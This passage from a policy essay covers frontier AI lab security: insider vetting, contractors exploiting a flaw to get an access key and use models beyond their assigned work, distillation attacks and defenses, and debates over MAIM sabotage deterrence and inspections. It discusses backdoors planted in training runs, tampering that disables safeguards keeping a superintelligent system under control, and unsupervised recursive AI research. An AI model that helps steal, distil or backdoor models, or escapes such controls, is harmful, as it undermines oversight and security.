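The companies have been more open about their defenses against human spies. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes another *Financial Times* investigation, published on November 24. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. A former NSA director sits on its board. Its offices have turnstiles and "tented spaces", and the meeting rooms for visitors are separate from the private ones. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching its own staff. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

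Anthropic told investors in its stock-market filing that it has been and expects to be "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities". It also warned that foreign states might pressure employees after they join. RAND's benchmark covers bribery starting at SL3 and planted job candidates starting at SL4, so hiring former intelligence officers addresses real gaps on the way to SL4, though it doesn't show how far along the companies are. These officers know what a foreign service would try, but as company employees they can no longer check applicants against government files.

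Employee vetting also doesn't cover the many people who work for a company's suppliers. About 50,000 people have provided human feedback for Anthropic's models through outside vendors, and only the vendors vetted them. In April 2026, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors at such vendors had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the key also gave access to Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took any weights, but a foreign intelligence service would probably be harder to detect than these contractors.

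### What strong weight security would leave exposed

A rival can copy much of what a model can do without having its weights. In September 2026, US agencies reported that six Chinese companies had copied capabilities by training their own models on the outputs of American ones. Protecting the weights does little to prevent this kind of copying, called distillation, because the distiller poses as an ordinary customer and collects answers that the company sells.

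A distillation attack can take far less data than stealing the weights. Anthropic counts one as successful if the attacker collects roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and a model trained on them gets measurably better at high-risk tasks such as coding, hacking or biology. If each transcript runs to 10,000 tokens (an illustrative figure), that comes to about 400 megabytes of text, or 0.02% of the size of a model with 2 terabytes of weights. An output limit at the rate RAND suggests for SL4 would let that much text through in a day and a half.

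Anthropic defends itself by making the transcripts less useful for training copycat models. A copycat learns most from seeing how the original model reasons, so customers get a summary of the reasoning instead of the full text. Agents also write short passages between actions to explain what they are about to do. Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, shortens and rewords any such passage of 50 to 500 tokens before the customer sees it.

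To test this, Anthropic trained base models on real transcripts with and without the defenses. The defenses clearly reduced what those models learned about coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. As of July 2026, the rewording covered only one model, Fable 5, and Anthropic described its defenses as "not yet highly robust" against someone who tries to get around them.

The surest protection against distillation is not to sell access to the model. In the August report, Anthropic described a model "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5" that it will use only inside the company. Outsiders can't query this model to distill it, so a foreign state that wants it has to break in or recruit an insider.

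Algorithmic insights are even harder to protect than weights. In their July 2026 report for RAND, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors against such insights, six more than RAND found for weights. An insight can leak in a conversation, so OpenAI's tented rooms and visitor rules serve a real purpose. Constantin mentions a listening device in one of the company's meeting rooms.

An AI company's secrets also include what its models discover. On December 2, 2026, the NSA warned that unpublished discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to encryption. A spy who obtained one of these discoveries could use it without access to the model that made it.

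### Known thefts

As of early December 2026, there was no publicly known theft of a leading closed model's weights. The Meta and Mistral leaks that RAND counted each came from someone who had legitimate access to a copy and passed it on, not from a break-in.

This is weak evidence that the defenses work. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, and most state operations never become public. On the day of the FT's story about the labs, the *New York Times* reported that hackers with suspected ties to China had used an AI-powered tool called Artex to breach the networks of several US government agencies, including sensitive ones at the CIA and FBI. If such attackers can get into those networks, a company at SL3 is unlikely to have kept them out through better security.

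States may not have tried very hard to steal model weights, because distillation gives them much of a model's value at far less risk. Anthropic expects that to change, since theft becomes more attractive as the company verifies customers more strictly and makes its models' outputs harder to train on. Its computing is also spreading across more providers, whose security is uneven.

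## Should AI projects be protected against a rival state's sabotage?

A state that can't steal a model's weights may still be able to stop the developer from using them. Missiles could hit the building that houses the developer's chips, and saboteurs could cut the power grid that supplies it. The developer also depends on a small number of chip factories. RAND designed SL5 to prevent theft, so most of these weak points would remain even if a company had every SL5 measure in place.

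SL5 would still hinder sabotage. A network that lets out almost no data would prevent a rival's spies from telling how far the project had got. It would also make cyberattacks harder, because saboteurs, like thieves, would have to break into the isolated network. Some strategists think these side effects could make war more likely, and that the leading states should therefore leave their AI projects vulnerable to each other's attacks.

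### The case for staying vulnerable

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang made the case in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Their subject is superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly every intellectual task. The argument has four steps:

1. A state might reach superintelligence well ahead of its rivals by letting AI systems do AI research with no humans involved. Hendrycks and his coauthors call this an "intelligence recursion". It could turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody can close.
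2. That state could then build weapons that overwhelm everyone else, perhaps even states with nuclear arms. If it lost control of the AI, everyone would be in danger, including its own people.
3. Rivals couldn't trust a promise not to use such power, so they would sabotage the project before it was finished. They might start with covert cyberattacks and go on to bomb data centers.
4. Each state can foresee this, so none of them makes a bid for dominance.

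They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction (MAD). They expect it to arise by itself, but also want states to maintain it.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) propose measures such as talks about red lines and a clear ladder of escalation. They also advise states not to harden their projects in ways that rivals could see as "a drastic escalation", which leaves room for ordinary security. The worry is about a project that rivals can neither monitor nor sabotage. Hardening on that scale takes years, and a rival that noticed it would know that its chance to stop the project was running out. Hendrycks and Khoja think that a state that hardened its project this way and refused to negotiate would confirm its hostile intentions.

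In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney gives different advice to people who prefer MAIM and people who prefer a race that the US tries to win alone. He tells those who prefer MAIM, "Don't pursue cybersecurity level 5", because weaker security lets rivals see more and makes their cyberattacks more effective, so they are less likely to resort to missiles. He advises those who prefer the race to harden data centers, spread training over many sites and threaten severe retaliation. Delaney doesn't choose between the two strategies. He thinks the choice depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe without extra time, and how good a future shared with China would be.

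His reason is weaker than it first appears, because cyberattacks are only the lowest level of the escalation he describes. The next is deniable physical damage, such as hiring local criminals to cut a data center's cables or damage its grid connection. SL5 would do little to prevent that, so a rival that lost its cyber options wouldn't have to go straight to missiles. Still, physical sabotage is more likely to kill someone, and a rival that can't see inside the project can't tell when it has done enough damage.

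Delaney also estimates how likely MAIM is to work, with the US in the lead and China as the rival. He puts a 70 percent chance on China coming to expect a near-total loss of power if the US reaches superintelligence alone. If so, he gives 60 percent to Chinese attacks that delay US development by at least six months. If that happens too, he gives 60 percent to the US backing down to avoid a world war. Together these come to about 25 percent. The same three numbers imply odds for the other outcomes:

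| Outcome | Chance |
|---|---|
| China doesn't expect to lose its power | 30% |
| China expects it, but doesn't cause a six-month delay | 28% |
| China causes the delay, and the US presses on | 17% |
| China causes the delay, and the US backs down | 25% |

In the first two rows, which total 58 percent, the US would gain little from staying open to sabotage and would still have exposed its weights to theft. The third row carries the greatest danger of war. These are one analyst's guesses, but even a MAIM supporter who shares them should expect vulnerability to benefit the US in only about one case in four.

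### The ABM Treaty

The best-known precedent for staying vulnerable on purpose is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to build nationwide defenses against long-range missiles. Each could defend two sites, with up to 100 interceptors at each, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site. The idea was that a country with good defenses might be tempted to strike first, since it could hope to stop whatever missiles the other side had left. Without such defenses, each side stayed exposed to retaliation and had good reason not to start a war. The US withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

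Hendrycks and Khoja don't invoke the treaty, and they describe the parallel with MAD as only a teaching aid. But the advice against SL5 resembles the treaty in that a state gives up a defense so that its rival feels safer.

The comparison between MAIM and MAD fails because MAIM depends on striking first. During the Cold War, cities were exposed, but each side protected its missiles in silos and submarines so that it could retaliate, and neither side gained by starting an attack. Under MAIM, the AI project is exposed, and the rival strikes it before anyone has attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that MAD is built on retaliation and MAIM on preemption, and they compare MAIM to US efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. That example is not very reassuring, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with, while the US and China both do.

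Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that MAIM inverts the logic of MAD. He says nuclear peace held because neither side could launch a successful first strike, so copying it means making first strikes on AI projects fail. He seems right about the history, which makes the Cold War weak evidence that MAIM would work. MAIM could still work, though, because the prospect of preemption can also deter a state.

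One part of the treaty does help the case against SL5. It barred each side from interfering with the other's satellites or hiding things from them, so each had to accept some kinds of spying. A state that secured its AI projects to SL5 would remove its rival's view of them without offering a substitute.

### Would the threat deter anyone?

In an earlier essay criticizing MAIM, Mazarr and two colleagues then at RAND, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, argued that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. They also pointed out that a state that halts its own project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so the threat gives it little reason to stop.

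Suppose, for illustration, that winning the race is worth 100 to a state, and that sabotage succeeds 60 percent of the time. Racing is then worth 40 on average and stopping is worth nothing, so the state races. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the state can also keep developing AI by methods its rivals tolerate, without handing the research over to AI systems. If that is worth 50, the state has a reason not to race. The reply is logically sound, but it depends on sabotage being reliable. If sabotage succeeds only 40 percent of the time, racing is worth 60, so the state races.

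In *Refining MAIM*, an individually authored essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis argues that sabotage would not be so reliable. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could go back to an earlier version. Even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 percent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have. In the war games he has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but this only slowed the projects down. He concludes that an effective threat would have to extend beyond AI projects, which carries a much higher risk of war.

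Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even if it didn't prevent superintelligence, because it would make a reckless race slower and more expensive. That is plausible, but much weaker than the original claim that no state would make a bid for dominance.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence reliable, including an unmistakable trigger, a known attacker and a counterstrike that almost certainly works. They argue that MAIM lacks some of these and may lack the rest. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't need all of them, because a government can fear sabotage without knowing who would carry it out, and vague red lines can still deter.

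They have a good point about attribution, but their example of a vague red line weakens their argument. US generals have suggested that the country might respond to a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no one has taken down the US power grid. If that threat protects the grid, it might protect AI data centers too. Wildeford and Delaney make this argument, citing a 2018 US policy document that contains a similar threat. China's leaders might decide that American dominance is a smaller risk than nuclear war, and leave the data centers alone.

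### What a rival can see

MAIM requires each side to know when the other is getting close to superintelligence. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), doubts that spies can find this out. They can count chips and data centers, but progress may come from better algorithms, as the Chinese company DeepSeek showed in January 2025 with a cheap model that surprised senior US officials. A missed breakthrough could let one side win, and a false alarm could start a conflict.

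Spies' false alarms about rival AI projects could easily outnumber their correct ones. If one rival project in 20 were a bid for dominance, and spies recognized 90 percent of those bids but also mistook 10 percent of ordinary projects for bids, about two-thirds of their alarms would be false. If tighter security at the labs lowered the first rate to 70 percent and raised the second to 20 percent, about five in six alarms would be false.

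This is the best argument against SL5, and it comes from Arnold, a critic of MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence would create such errors, with or without MAIM, and that more transparency would reduce them. They are right that the fear doesn't depend on MAIM. But governments that have planned and practiced sabotage will probably act on false alarms more often than governments that haven't.

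Letting a rival monitor an AI project also makes theft easier. Arnold notes in AI Frontiers that monitoring a rival's progress is hard to separate from stealing its secrets to get ahead. A spy with enough access to tell whether AI systems are running a lab's research may also be able to steal some of that research.

### The case for hardening

If Chinese intelligence can steal a lab's weights, other capable intelligence services can too, and any of them might lose its copy to criminals or terrorists. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official, wants the US government to help protect weights against both theft and sabotage. Rosen and Covino say in *After Mythos* that most frontier companies are exposed to highly capable criminals as well as states.

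Theft can also erase a lead. Wildeford and Delaney point out that China could stay competitive by stealing models even if its own industry couldn't keep up. That is bad for anyone who wants the US to stay ahead, but someone who mainly fears war may welcome it, because a China that expects to steal the next model has less reason to bomb the data center that trains it. An unsigned comment on their essay calls weight theft "arguably a type of maiming attack", since it narrows the gap between states. But sabotage narrows the gap by slowing the leader down, whereas theft creates a second copy of a dangerous model, which does nothing to reduce the risk of losing control of AI and probably adds to it.

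The third danger is sabotage that the victim doesn't notice. Delaney suggests that China could plant a backdoor in an American training run, or merely claim to have done so, and leave the US unable to trust its own model for military work. But the saboteur can't be sure what else a corrupted model will do. Rehman, writing about AI and nuclear weapons for the Modern War Institute at West Point, warns that tampering could disable the safeguards that keep a superintelligent system under control. He suggests that nuclear powers might eventually put some kinds of tampering off limits. MAIM is partly meant to stop states from losing control of AI, but this kind of sabotage could cause that loss of control.

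Mazarr instead proposes that the US and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that the US hide, disperse and harden its own so that a strike would achieve little. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise proposes deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) gives a reason not to rely on restraint alone. In its simplest model of the US-China race, both countries would grow fastest by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does. Hardening could reduce that incentive by making sabotage less effective.

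Mazarr's plan depends on his forecast that superintelligence will arrive in many small, uneven steps, so that neither side faces a moment when it must strike or lose. If an intelligence recursion does produce a sudden lead, a hardened American project would frighten China more and leave it fewer mild ways to respond. Even a mistaken belief in such a lead could have this effect, as Mueller argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays that RAND published with the University of Pennsylvania. He divides the ways to avert an attack into protection, threats of retaliation and reassurance. Threats of retaliation work poorly against covert sabotage, because the victim may not know whom to punish. Protection is therefore more valuable against hackers than against missiles, whose source is easier to identify.

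### A middle level, or inspections

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes keeping weights away from rogue actors such as terrorists while leaving AI projects vulnerable to sabotage by rival states. This seems to call for a middle level on RAND's scale. SL3 is too weak, since it isn't meant to stop even standard state operations. SL4 fits better in theory, because it is vulnerable mainly to a leading state's top-priority operations. A state that fears for its survival would surely give sabotage that priority.

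But a leading state can run only a handful of those operations a year, and MAIM requires it to monitor several companies constantly. SL4 might therefore leave China able to attack an AI project but unable to tell when it should. And as AI gives criminals some of the hacking skills of states, it becomes harder to keep criminals out while letting states in.

Choosing what to protect may work better than choosing a security level. A developer could guard the weights strictly against copying and tampering, but leave its data centers above ground, far from cities and on ordinary power lines. Outsiders could then still halt the project, but they couldn't steal or corrupt the model. Delaney lists remote sites among the measures for people who prefer MAIM, because sabotage there would kill fewer people. The drawbacks of this arrangement are that a saboteur would need physical attacks and that spies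 would still see very little. The draft SL5 standard, by contrast, is meant to keep models available as well as uncorrupted.

Inspections would then have to replace spying as the way states monitor each other's AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja point to early work on verifying where chips are and on using AI to help inspect data centers. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, the threat of sabotage gives a state the leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis objects in the MIRI essay that this is circular, because the state can't make that threat credibly until it can see when a rival crosses the line. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that civilian and military AI are so alike that thorough checks would expose military and commercial secrets. The problem is worse at an SL5 site, because the inspectors would work for the state that the site is built to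 keep out.

Inspectors could stay outside the isolated network and measure its power use or count the chips going in. That would show how big a project is, but not whether AI systems are running the research. Abecassis would draw the red line earlier, for example at the concentration of chips in data centers. Inspectors could check that from outside, but an earlier line would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI. Delaney recommends research on verification to both camps. Without it, a government that moved its best models into SL5 facilities would have no good way to convince a rival that those models weren't already designing their successors.
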